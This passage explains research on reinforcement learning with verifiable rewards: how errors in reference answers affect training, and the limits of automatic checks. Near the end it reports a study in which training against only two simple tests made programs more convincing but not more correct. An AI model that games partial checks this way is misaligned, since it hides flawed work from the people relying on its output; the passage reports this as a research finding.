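Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with the prediction that errors mainly slow learning when the check is right more often than wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error, with measurable losses when 20–30% of the reference answers were wrong. Both can be right, because slower learning lowers accuracy if training stops after a fixed number of steps. Results for Qwen models may also make training look more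 tolerant of errors than it is, since other researchers have found that these models can improve even with incorrect rewards.

Fatigue doesn't affect automatic checks, so they can detect an error in the last line as easily as one in the first. But they can't settle matters of taste, and a check that covers only part of a task can be misleading. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, and training made the programs more convincing but not noticeably more correct.
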